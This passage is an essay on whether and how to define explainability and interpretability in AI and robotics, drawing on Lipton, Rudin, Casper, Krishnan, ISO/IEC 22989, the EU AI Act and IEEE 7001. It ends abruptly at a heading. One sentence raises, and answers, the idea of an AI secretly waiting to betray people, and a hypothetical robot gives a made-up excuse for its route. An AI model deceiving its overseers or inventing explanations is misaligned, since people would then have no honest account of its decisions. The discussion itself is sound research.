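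The argument requires one word to have many senses. Wallkötter and colleagues also found this, and complain that authors with different ideas often use the same term. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) found the same in their survey of the terminology, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*. They sort existing definitions of interpretability into three types. Some concern formal properties of the system, such as a proof that it computes the right output, some concern what the user gets out of an explanation, and others treat interpretability as a property that can't be observed directly and depends on factors such as the number of features in a model.

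Authors also disagree about how the terms fit together. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, treat explainability as part of transparency, but cite a paper that does the reverse. They think such differences matter mainly as a sign that nobody agrees on what the words mean. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in the field, still finds no consensus on what an explanation is.

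In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that many papers called models interpretable without saying what this meant. Either everyone agreed on the meaning and nobody had written it down, or the term was ill-defined. His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

Part of Lipton's evidence is that researchers want interpretable models for different reasons. They want to trust a model, find causes, check that it will work in new conditions, get useful information from it or make sure that it is fair. These motives can conflict. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction fit the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have stopped giving them that extra treatment. Someone who wants to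 catch this kind of mistake needs an explanation that exposes it, while someone who only wants doctors to trust the model may prefer one that doesn't. Lipton warns that optimising explanations to satisfy people can produce plausible but misleading ones.

The technical notions of interpretability also conflict. Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through all its calculations in a reasonable time, *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and *algorithmically transparent* if people understand the procedure that trained it, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. Suppose one hospital robot chooses its corridor by adding up 3,000 weighted sensor readings and another uses a small neural network with ten inputs. The first robot is more algorithmically transparent,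 but the second might be easier to simulate.

Lipton contrasts all three with *post-hoc* interpretability, in which words, pictures or examples give people useful information about a decision without necessarily showing how the model works. A hospital porter is interpretable only in this sense, because he can say why he took the long corridor but nobody can trace the decision through his brain.

The premise that people use the word in many senses is true, although long lists can exaggerate how many. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) lists 36 notions related to explainability, but many of these, such as persuasiveness and efficiency, are qualities that explanations may have rather than meanings of the word.

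### How the senses might be related

Whether a word with many senses can be defined depends on how the senses are related. If a word is simply ambiguous, it needs several definitions. "Bank" has one for rivers and one for money, and nobody looks for a general definition that covers both. Lipton's notions are partly like this, and each can still have an exact definition. Two people who disagree about the silent robot with fifteen readable rules can stop arguing once they notice that one means simulatability and the other means post-hoc interpretability.

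Other words have one meaning that applies differently to different people. A shop may be nearby for a driver but not for someone on foot, although "nearby" means the same for both. Such a word can have a general definition, as long as the definition mentions the person for whom the word applies. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mention the audience in their definition for this reason, and the templates from requirements engineering have a blank for it.

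Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, call "explanation" a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that holds several meanings, which different people interpret differently. The remedy is to unpack the word and define each part separately. They unpack "explanation" into what the explanation is for, what its audience knows and what the system can report.

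Their example is a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer may want to know how the car interpreted its inputs, a passenger may need to know that the crash was meant to save a life, and a court may want to know which rules led to the decision so it can assign responsibility. But these people don't clearly mean different things by "explanation". They all want information that helps them understand why the car hit the wall, but they need different information because they have different questions. The same templates would cover all of them. Gilpin and colleagues have a better case when they point out that researchers and users move between technical and everyday senses of the word as if they were the same.

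In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that board games, ball games and card games resemble each other in overlapping ways, like members of a family, but he could find no feature that all games share. Explainability may be similar. A robot that exaggerates a reach and a robot that says what it is doing both reveal an intention. A robot that says why it turned and a printed decision tree both give the grounds for a decision. But the exaggerated reach and the printed tree have little in common. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) gives some support, since it finds five major philosophical theories of explanation, each with its own definition, and no complete agreement between them.

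If explainability is a family resemblance concept, no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will correctly describe how people use the word. A dictionary could describe it by typical examples instead. Wittgenstein allowed that people can draw a boundary around such a concept for a special purpose, so a hospital could still define the word for a contract.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are essentially contested. People agree that the word names something valuable but argue about what deserves the name, and no definition can end the argument because each one favors one side. "Explainable" is also a term of praise, and a robot manufacturer has an obvious interest in a definition that its robots satisfy. But Gallie also thought that the rivals in such a dispute all claim to continue the achievement of a common model, and explainability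 has no such model, except perhaps MYCIN. Many definitions of explainability also don't compete. A researcher who proves theorems about perceptrons and one who questions nurses can use different definitions without disagreeing. Where there is a real dispute, an author can still give a definition but should defend it, as with a definition of democracy.

### Interpretability as specific to a domain

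In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against a general definition for a different reason. She says interpretability can't have one because it depends on the domain. For instance, making a model sparse, so that it uses only a few features, helps in some domains but not in others.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put this into mathematics. They choose a model *f* by minimising

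(1/*n*) Σ Loss(*f*, *zᵢ*) + *C* × InterpretabilityPenalty(*f*),

sometimes with further constraints on *f*. The first term is the model's average error over *n* cases, *zᵢ* is a single case, and *C* determines how much accuracy one is prepared to give up for interpretability.

Suppose the cases are the hospital robot's past trips, the loss is 1 whenever the robot picks a different corridor from an experienced porter, and the penalty is its number of rules. Let *C* be 0.01. A robot with fifteen rules that is wrong on 4 per cent of trips scores 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19. A robot with five rules that is wrong on 10 per cent scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is better because lower scores are preferred. This penalty makes sense because people find a short list of rules easier to follow. If the robot chose its route from camera images, the equivalent penalty might be the number of pixels it uses, which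 would favour a robot that decides from a handful of pixels. Rudin and colleagues point out that nobody would find such a model interpretable.

The example shows that no single penalty works everywhere, but not that interpretability has no general definition. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. This definition is general, even though the constraints vary by domain. They also compare interpretability to predictive performance, which people measure by accuracy in one field and by something else in another. The comparison counts against Rudin's earlier conclusion, because needing different measures for different tasks doesn't make "performance" meaningless or undefinable.

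*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) follows the same pattern. It declines to offer a new definition because, it says, a domain-specific notion eludes restrictive ones. But it then makes interpretability proportional to how well a given person can understand a model's decision process from the model alone. The domain-specific view therefore gives a good reason to leave parts of a definition to be filled in for each domain. It is a weak basis for defining the word, though, because those parts contain almost everything of interest. A hospital, for example, would still have to find out which constraints help its nurses.

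### What the definitions share

Wallkötter and colleagues give the main evidence against the premise that the word's senses have no common core. They say the definitions in the papers they reviewed share three features. Each definition refers to a capability of the agent or a part of the system, specifies the robot's inner workings, such as its intentions or plans, as the thing to explain or signal, and treats a human as the recipient of the explanation.

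They used these shared aspects to define the explainability of an embodied social agent as its ability to provide information about its inner workings through social cues, so that an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. The cues in their papers were mostly speech, text, movement and images.

The agreement partly results from how they chose the papers. Their search required a term such as "human-robot", and they discarded papers that had no embodied agent or no human present, so almost any remaining definition would mention an agent and a human. Outside their sample, *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* defines explainability as the potential of information to be used for explaining, which makes it a property of the information and not of an agent.

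The focus on inner workings is a more informative finding, because the search didn't require it. But the review's own list of definitions includes exceptions. One paper on the list is about conveying features of an object, such as its weight. Another is about making a robot's movements comply with what a person intends, which can be done without telling the person anything. Lipton also notes that an interpretation can be informative without showing a model's inner workings, as when a diagnostic program points to similar cases.

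Even if every definition had these three aspects, they would not settle the disputed cases. A robot that says "The short corridor is wet" is describing a floor. The sentence is about the robot's inner workings only if it also counts as a report of what the robot believes, which seems a fair reading. But then a robot that lifts a box slowly to show people that the box is heavy also reports a belief, and it's hard to say whether this robot is explaining itself or just describing the box.

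The silent robot with fifteen readable rules isn't explainable by Wallkötter and colleagues' definition, because it gives the nurse no information through social cues about why it turned. But the three shared aspects don't include using social cues. An engineer could accept all three and still call the robot explainable, because its rules are part of the system, describe its inner workings and are readable by a human.

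Legible movement is another disputed case. Wallkötter and colleagues treat legibility and explainability as similar notions. A robot that swings its arm wide to show which cup it is reaching for lets an observer infer why its arm is moving, so it seems to meet their definition even if it can't answer questions. But the goal alone doesn't explain the route the arm takes, and the definition doesn't specify how much of the behaviour the observer must be able to infer.

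The core meaning that the senses share is good enough for a dictionary. A newcomer could learn from it what the robot papers are mostly about, and it excludes qualities such as speed and battery life. But a certifier couldn't use it to decide which robots are explainable. The premise should therefore be that the senses share a core too vague to decide disputed cases, which is true, at least for robots.

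### Fixing one sense

The remaining premise is that fixing one sense excludes legitimate uses or misleads readers. But an author who stipulates a meaning for one paper doesn't stop anyone else from using the word differently. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), for example, defines interpretability mainly by a model's form. Under that definition, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether its constant has the correct value or is simply 1. By the same reasoning, a hospital robot that gives a wet floor far too small a penalty is as interpretable as one that gives it the right penalty. The definition was written for physicists and wouldn't help a nurse much in working with the robot.

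An author who needs several senses can number them. Markus and colleagues, having complained about the terminology, give three numbered definitions, which in outline are:

1. A system is *explainable* if its model is interpretable in itself, or if it comes with an explanation that is interpretable and faithful.
2. An explanation is *interpretable* if it is clear, meaning that it gives a single rationale that is similar for similar cases, and if it is not too complex.
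3. An explanation is *faithful* if it is complete, meaning that it describes all of the model's behaviour well enough for someone to compute the output from the input, and if it is correct.

These definitions settle some cases that Wallkötter and colleagues' core leaves open. The silent robot with fifteen readable rules is explainable, at least to engineers, because its rules are interpretable in themselves. A robot that runs on an unreadable network and always talks about crowds is not explainable, because its explanation is unfaithful. The definitions also exclude a legitimate explanation, "The short corridor is wet", as incomplete, since nobody could compute the robot's route from it without knowing about the cups, let alone its route on other days. But a reader can see this from the definition, and an author who wants to count the sentence as an explanation can drop the completeness requirement.

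The danger of misleading readers is more serious. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model that approximated its predictions. That model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, so a model that includes race can match the predictions of one that doesn't.

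In machine learning, Rudin says, an "explanation" is usually a second model that reproduces most of what the original model does. In ordinary English, an explanation gives the actual reason. Someone who confuses the two senses can end up telling a defendant that a program marked him as a risk because he is black, when the program never used his race. Rudin proposes calling these second models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. This is a good reason to change the word, but not to leave it undefined, because anyone who wants to replace "explanation" with "summary" in the right places must first say how the two differ.

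How misleading a stipulated definition is depends largely on how far it departs from ordinary usage. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) calls interpretability broad and poorly defined, then defines interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. By this definition, a hospital that uses a model of the robot's log to learn that the floors are wettest on Monday mornings is doing interpretable machine learning, even if nobody knows how the robot picks a corridor. A reader who skipped the definition would probably expect the term to require that knowledge. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* recommends that definitions take account of existing usage, because completely new meanings are more likely to add to the confusion than to resolve it.

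The premise is false as a claim about every way of fixing the word's meaning. It is true of a definition that claims to replace all the others, and of one that gives a familiar word an unfamiliar meaning without a clear warning. The argument therefore shows that a single definition is unlikely to both fit all existing usage and settle the disputed cases. It doesn't rule out a general definition with blanks to fill in, or an exact one for a single paper or contract.

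The word's many meanings do not excuse authors who call a system explainable without saying what they mean. Lipton, who did much to show how many meanings "interpretability" has, concluded that any claim about it should specify a definition.

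## The case for leaving the term undefined, and the case against

A definition of "explainability" might not be worth having, even if the word's many senses don't prevent anyone from defining it. Two arguments for this view start from what people want explanations for, and would hold even if everybody used the word in the same way. But there is more than one way to do without a general definition, and some involve a lot of defining.

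### Declining to define, defining locally and dropping the word

A researcher who doesn't want to define explainability for everyone can use the word without defining it, define it for a single paper, or stop using it and describe what she wants in other terms. A missing definition doesn't show that a researcher chose any of these options. She may have thought the meaning was obvious, or not thought about it.

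*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) defines explainability locally, as an autonomous agent's ability to produce records of its decisions and understandable reasoning for why it made them. Under this definition, the robot in the corridor would have to keep a log as well as tell the nurse about the wet floor. The paper then questions whether explanations are the key to public trust in robots. People need access to the robot to get an explanation after the event, and someone who passes it once in a public place may not have that access. The paper instead favors robots that communicate implicitly as they act. The local definition is useful even to people who doubt the value of explanations, because if "explainability" covered every way of making a robot understandable, implicit communication would be a form of it and this objection would be hard to state.

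Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, recommends moving past the word "interpretable". His example is a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. It is interpretable if the word means "simple". It may be if the word means "able to give verbal explanations", since a separate tool could supply them. It certainly isn't if the word means "able to explain what the outcome depends on in the world". For a human decision-maker, he says, the answers are nearly the opposite. But following his advice would require more defining, because he wants researchers to replace the word with more specific definitions and decide which of them matter.

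Explicit refusals to define explainability seem to be rare in work on robots and agents. Sakai and Nagai doubt that "What is an explanation?" has a complete answer, but they do define explainability. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) say there is no detailed, easily reusable definition of what makes an autonomous system explainable, or of how explainability overlaps with transparency, explicability or traceability. They still give a short definition of their own, which is that explainable autonomous systems can explain and justify their decisions to humans. They conclude that engineers must find out from each system's stakeholders what it needs to explain and how. In earlier work, they and others had begun to do this by showing 16 stakeholders scenarios from the nuclear industry and asking what they would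 want to know.

Their design shows how much an engineer can build from a short definition and some concrete questions. A rover patrols a store of radioactive waste and must keep its distance from the drums. Its operator can ask, "Why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?" The rover has stored its sensor readings, the belief it formed from them and the plan that belief triggered, so it can answer that there was an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. A safety inspector can also ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The program's explanation component then sends the instruction to the decision-making component as a dry run. The plan fails, and the rover answers that X is too close to a drum.

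The hospital robot could answer "Why can't you take the short corridor?" in the same way before anyone had loaded the medicine. An engineer could test for both abilities without a general definition of explainability. But Luckcuck and colleagues had only designed the system, not built it, and it was not yet known whether its answers would satisfy operators and inspectors.

The clearest refusal to define the term comes from research on explainable AI in general. In *Social Construction of XAI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2022) argue that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage of the field. They draw on a theory from the sociology of technology that says different social groups interpret the same technology differently until one interpretation becomes standard, which is called closure. They argue that forcing closure too early can stifle innovation and lead to premature conclusions.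 Their argument still allows each group to have its own definition and the field to agree on one later.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* takes nearly the opposite view, that it would be better to define the terms once and for all. But it recommends that researchers first collect and compare current usages and establish criteria for judging proposed definitions, which would take some time. As with "planet", it may make sense to fix the meaning of "explainability" when somebody has to make a decision that depends on it.

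### Interpretability as a means to an end

The machine-learning researcher Stephen Casper once wanted a definition. A draft of his post *EIS II* defined an interpretability tool as any method that makes it possible to predict or describe something new about a system better. He still thinks this definition is acceptable, but he has stopped caring about any particular one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

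1. Engineers want interpretability tools only because the tools help them do something else, such as evaluating or debugging a model.
2. For those purposes, interpretability tools are interchangeable with other methods.
3. If they are interchangeable, a line around interpretability tools is arbitrary, and it can lead engineers to favour a worse method because of what it is called.

Therefore, the term has no fundamental importance for an engineer, who can do without a definition of it.

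Casper supports the second premise with a parable based on a real case from 2015, in which Google's image software labelled some black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, an expert on how neural networks work internally, puts great effort into finding the parts of the network that seem responsible. When another researcher edits the network as her hypothesis suggests, it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few black people and suggests making it more representative, which mostly fixes the problem. A definition of interpretability that included only Alice's work might have led Google to fund her instead of Bob.

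The parable is invented, so it shows that simple methods can win but not how often they do. Casper admits that Alice's work might lead to more useful insights later. He also considers the objection that studying a network's internal mechanisms deserves special attention because it might reveal an AI system that is secretly waiting to betray people. He replies that AI can cause immense harm without deception, and that there are other ways to deal with deception.

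One reader of the post disputed the third premise by pointing to electric cars. Early ones were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, but people judged them by a separate standard, and most people are now impressed by the results. This is a fair reply. Judging a young technology by a separate standard requires at least a rough definition of which methods belong to it.

The argument also doesn't carry over easily from interpretability to explainability, and Casper doesn't apply it there. An engineer trying to improve the robot might find a report that it picks the right corridor on 85 per cent of trips as helpful as an explanation. The nurse wants to know why the robot has just turned the wrong way, which she can't learn from the report, so the two methods aren't interchangeable for her. Even when methods are interchangeable, someone may need to tell them apart. Stairs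 and a lift both get people to the next floor, but if a building code requires a lift, the builder needs to know what counts as one.

### Stating the aims directly

Casper quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan says that in many cases where people cite a black-box problem, interpretability is a means to a further end, and solving the underlying problem doesn't have to involve anything that looks like an interpretation of the algorithm. Focusing on interpretability then narrows the search for solutions because it treats one possible solution as if it were the problem itself. She concludes that, where possible, people should discuss the ends instead.

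Suppose a hospital worries that its robot will spill medicine. It could demand an explainable robot and have someone read the explanations to spot risky trips. It could also buy cups with lids, or require in the contract that the robot spill no more than one cup in a thousand. If the hospital starts by defining explainability, it may never consider using lids.

Krishnan's advice is good for a hospital that just wants to avoid spills. But it applies only "where possible", and sometimes an explanation is itself the goal or the only way to reach it. Even if errors are rare, an investigator who has to find out why the robot spilled the medicine needs the actual reason, and so does a patient who wants to challenge a decision about her treatment.

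People may also find the ends as hard to state as the means. Replacing "explainable" with "trustworthy" in a contract would give the supplier a new word to argue about. The Google case has the same difficulty. Another reader of Casper's post pointed out that Google's solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. This fully achieved the aim of never giving that label to a person, but it failed if the aim was software that could recognise both people and gorillas. People can see the difference without defining interpretability, but they still have to state the aim more carefully than "fix the labels".

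### A definition offered in reply

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) report in *What is Interpretability?* that Krishnan also considers pursuing definitions misguided. They find her claim that other solutions exist compelling, but say it doesn't follow that people should give up defining interpretability, especially when the field keeps confusing it with explainability and understandability.

Erasmus and colleagues define the terms separately. In their account, an explanation has three parts: the thing to be explained, the information that explains it, and a process, such as deduction, that connects the two. It doesn't have to be understood by anyone. Suppose an outcome *x* follows by deduction from a law **L** and some observations **E**. If someone replaces **L** with a hundred more detailed laws that together imply **L**, *x* still follows. The longer explanation is harder to understand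 but is just as much an explanation. They make similar arguments for three other philosophical accounts of explanation, based on statistics, causes and mechanisms, and conclude that complexity never makes anything less explainable.

They apply this to an 18-layer neural network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. One can explain a particular classification by listing every weight in the network, the numbers that make up the image and the rule that selects the most probable class, because the classification follows from these. Hardly anyone would understand this explanation, so someone must interpret it by turning it into one that is easier to understand. Interpretability is the ability to provide such an interpretation.

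An interpretation can cover fewer cases than the original explanation. For example, if a network computes the absolute value |*x*|, one can say more simply that it returns *x* for positive numbers. An interpretation can also replace the network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that gives approximately the same outputs. But Erasmus and colleagues note that trees built to imitate useful networks tend to be very large, and so hard to follow.

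This account is more exact than most, but it counts the silent robot as explainable even when its builders can't say why it turned. If a neural network steers the robot, anyone with the network's weights and the camera image could in principle deduce the word "long". Erasmus and colleagues expect readers to object to this consequence. They answer that science always involves some unsatisfying explanations and that interpretation can improve them.

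Erasmus and colleagues' definition of *interpretability* is much closer to what most people mean by explainability. The robot with the list of weights isn't interpretable, because its builders can't turn the list into anything a person can follow. The silent robot with fifteen readable rules is interpretable, because an engineer can restate the rules for the nurse. The story about a bed in the corridor doesn't meet the definition, because nobody could derive it from a correct explanation of the turn. Erasmus and colleagues leave open what makes one explanation more understandable than another, so nobody can use the definition to certify a robot without first adding a theory of understanding.

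The paper only partly answers Krishnan. Definitions can still be useful when other solutions exist, but someone who thinks they are a poor use of time will want to know what this one achieves. Erasmus and colleagues say that it removes a paradox. If more accurate medical systems are less explainable, and doctors need explanations to judge whether they can trust a system, then doctors are less able to judge the more accurate systems. On their account, greater complexity makes a system harder to understand but no less explainable. That locates the problem more precisely, but knowing that an explanation exists doesn't help a doctor who can't understand it.

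### Whether missing definitions hold research back

In *Position*, Michal Moshkovitz and colleagues take the opposite view to Krishnan's. They argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before saying what the methods should achieve. If a paper doesn't state what its explanations are for, nobody can test whether they succeed or compare them with another paper's, so results don't accumulate.

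Lipton made a similar complaint in 2017, writing that the only proof that a model was interpretable was sometimes an appealing picture. If a paper never states what the picture is supposed to do, a reader can't say it fails. *Position* gives a related example, the long dispute over whether "attention", the weights a language model gives to different words, counts as an explanation. Researchers have several tests of whether an explanation is faithful, which measure different things, so the same explanation can pass one and fail another.

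Moshkovitz and colleagues also counted how often papers contain definitions. They searched the abstracts of 2023 and 2024 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for "explainability", "interpretability" and the matching adjectives. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the 617 papers that mainly claimed to study explainability and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, 77 per cent proposed new methods, but only 11 per cent contained any formal definition of explainability objectives and 11 per cent included user studies.

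To check the model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 of them (88 per cent). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70 to 96 per cent. Since the checks covered 20 different questions, probably only one or two concerned definitions. If the model was wrong about definitions in 12 per cent of papers, the true share with a formal definition could be as low as 1 per cent or as high as 23, which is rare in either case. But the question was only about formal definitions, and some of the other papers may have defined their aims well in plain English.

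They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. Together, the respondents reported 40 methods, 16 of which did the same general job of scoring how much each input contributed to an output. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight said they hadn't known which method to choose. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. The researchers caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that in earlier work practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

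These figures show that definitions are rare and that practitioners have trouble, but they don't show that the rarity causes the trouble. To show that, one would have to compare papers that define their aims with papers that don't, for instance by checking whether other researchers reuse results more often from the papers that do. The trouble may have other causes, such as the cost of user studies, which *Position* itself gives as a reason there are so few. *Position* does cite research on counterfactual explanations as an encouraging case, because it has a precise objective, to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the outcome, and people can criticise a method for missing it. But a method can meet that objective and still produce useless advice, such as telling someone to be younger.

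Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three alternative views. One is that the field is too immature for foundations, since many existing methods are broken and researchers should discard them rather than build theories around them. They reply that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods, and can include the goals and tests future methods should meet. Another view is that new methods produce useful results sooner, which they accept but consider shortsighted.

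The remaining argument for leaving the term undefined is that agreement will emerge from practice, as it did in deep learning, where working methods came before the theory. Proponents of a definition reply that measurably better predictions clearly showed progress in deep learning, and that explainability has no comparable sign. This is a good reply, but it supports having a measure of success more than it supports defining the field's central word. Deep-learning researchers could tell that their image classifiers were improving without agreeing on what intelligence is.

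In its checklist for authors, *Position* asks whether a paper precisely defines its own "explainability sub-goal", with a particular use and particular people in mind, rather than explainability in general. It says the definition need not be purely mathematical, provided that it specifies what the method explains and to whom. Ehsan and Riedl could agree with all of this. The paper argues against saying nothing, and gives no reason to think that a researcher who states a narrower aim and avoids the word "explainability" has done anything wrong.

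### Who needs a fixed meaning

An engineer fixing a robot can usually manage with a list of things to find out. A fixed meaning matters more when parties with different interests must apply the same word, such as a hospital that has paid for an explainable robot and a supplier that says it has delivered one. Leue and colleagues write their definitions for this kind of requirement.

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that the aim is to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system's course of action was the best one. The note separates explanation from justification. The definition also differs from the one used in model reconciliation, where a complete explanation has to make the robot's plan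 the best one in the observer's model.

The robot that says "The short corridor is wet" passes, because the wet floor was an important factor in its choice of route. The remark about the quiet corridor and the story about the bed fail, since neither names anything that influenced the robot. The silent robot with fifteen readable rules probably fails too, unless a printout of the rules counts as the system expressing them. The weak point is the word "humans", which includes engineers. An engineer can understand "traversal cost exceeded on edge 4", so a supplier could claim that a robot that says this to nurses is explainable. The hospital would still need to name the audience in its contract.

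Policymakers have used the word more loosely. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of documents from the EU, the US and the UK, found that they discuss three types of explainability, while the vast majority of research papers deal only with the technical type. Developers who want to comply may therefore find little research to help them with the other two.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The nurse has no such right when a robot takes the long corridor, but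 a patient might have one if a hospital made her wait because an emergency triage system advised it, since the Act lists such systems as high-risk.

The Act set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, but the article covers only listed high-risk systems, so it may be of limited use until then.

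Article 86 requires an explanation, although the Act doesn't define explainability. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, and the article specifies what the explanation must cover. A doctor could fulfil this duty by writing to the patient, even if the triage system can't explain anything itself, as long as the hospital knows enough about how the system affected the decision. This is close to what Krishnan recommends, since the law describes what the patient should receive and lets the hospital decide how to provide it. But if the patient finds the letter baffling and the hospital says it is clear, a court will have to decide what "clear and meaningful" means and to whom the explanation must be clear.

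## Standards and scoresheets that list attributes of a system

A hospital and a supplier who can't agree on what "explainable" means may still agree on what the robot has to do. Their contract could require the robot to answer "Why did you just do that?" and its makers to supply a manual. Each of these is an attribute, a feature that someone can check separately. The standard IEEE 7001 lists attributes that matter to five groups of people, and a scoresheet published in 2025 lists attributes of the system as a whole.

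### The definitions in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 covers the transparency of autonomous systems, from care robots to programs that recommend loans. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft standard in *IEEE P7001*. They treat transparency as an ethical value and write that arguably no ethical value can have a universally accepted definition. But a standard still needs to define its subject, so they supply their own definitions.

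Winfield and colleagues define transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, someone who needs to understand the system. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of some action or decision, and come in a form meaningful to that person. They define explainability as the extent to which the system's internal state and decision-making are accessible to non-experts. This makes explainability the part of transparency that non-experts can use. They call this definition of explainability "workable" and don't claim it is universal.

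The definition of transparency works well for the robot in the corridor. "The short corridor is wet" passes. The story about the bed fails because it is dishonest, the remark about the quiet corridor because it has nothing to do with what caused the turn, and "traversal cost exceeded on edge 4" because a nurse wouldn't understand it. The case is harder when fresh polish makes the robot's sensor read a dry floor as wet. Most people would call the robot's report an honest mistake, but it fails because Winfield and colleagues take "honest" to exclude anything false.

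Their definition of explainability is looser. The silent robot with fifteen readable rules is barely explainable, because only an engineer can access the rules, although it may be very transparent to a safety inspector. If the supplier prints the rules in plain English and gives them to the nurses, the robot becomes more explainable even though the robot itself hasn't changed. Under this definition, it is also unclear whether a nurse who has the printout but can't follow it has access to the robot's decision-making.

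The finished standard, IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), is still active and has no later edition. IEEE (2022) gives its publication date as 4 March 2022 and lists no current projects for the group that wrote it.

### Five groups and six levels

The standard covers end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. Every level above 0 defines a requirement, and an assessor checks whether the required property is demonstrably present. Anyone can see whether a robot has a data recorder, even though transparency as a whole isn't a physical quantity like energy consumption.

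These are the levels for end users, in the simplified form that Winfield and colleagues give for robots.

| Level | What the robot must have |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in spoken or displayed text |
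| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

Winfield and colleagues left level 5 undefined. The wording here comes from an August 2021 draft, which Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) used in *Mind The Gap*. They report that the parts they studied did not change significantly in the published version.

The users' levels aren't cumulative, since a robot can answer "why?" and have no manual, so an assessor should list every level it meets. The investigators' levels each include the one before, starting with a device that records the scene around the robot. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements, and level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions in a standard format. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

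The hospital robot would need level 3 to tell the nurse why it turned. If it spills the medicine, an investigator with a level 3 log could see that the robot chose the short corridor but would need level 4 to see why.

### A teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner

Winfield and colleagues illustrate an assessment with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that connects to the internet, chats with a child, recognises faces through its camera eyes, and shuffles and crawls. An earlier study of its ethical risks recommended a data recorder, and Winfield and colleagues assume the makers have added one.

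| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers risks such as addiction and over-trusting, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and how its makers validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
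| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

Level 2 means something different in each row where it appears, so a parent would learn nothing from the average of the highest levels, which is 1.8. The separate rows show that nobody can ask the bear why it did something, because it doesn't reach level 3 for users. If it crawls towards the stairs, the log will record what its sensors received and how it moved, but not necessarily why it decided to go there.

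The standard can also be used to specify a system before anyone builds it. In a second invented example, a company plans a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and requires only levels 1 and 2 for users. It leaves out the "why?" and "what if?" functions because the robot will have few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate. Winfield and colleagues think it is valuable that the company has to justify leaving out the higher levels. If a hospital used the same specification for the robot with the medicine, a nurse could not ask the robot why it was turning, and a light could show that it was turning but not that the floor was wet.

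A system complies with P7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one group. For the general public, level 1 requires a robot to identify itself as an autonomous system, so a robot that says "I am a robot" and provides no other information is compliant. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant with P7001" would be misleading and that the proper description gives the level for each group, but a supplier might leave the levels out.

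### Whether yes or no is always possible

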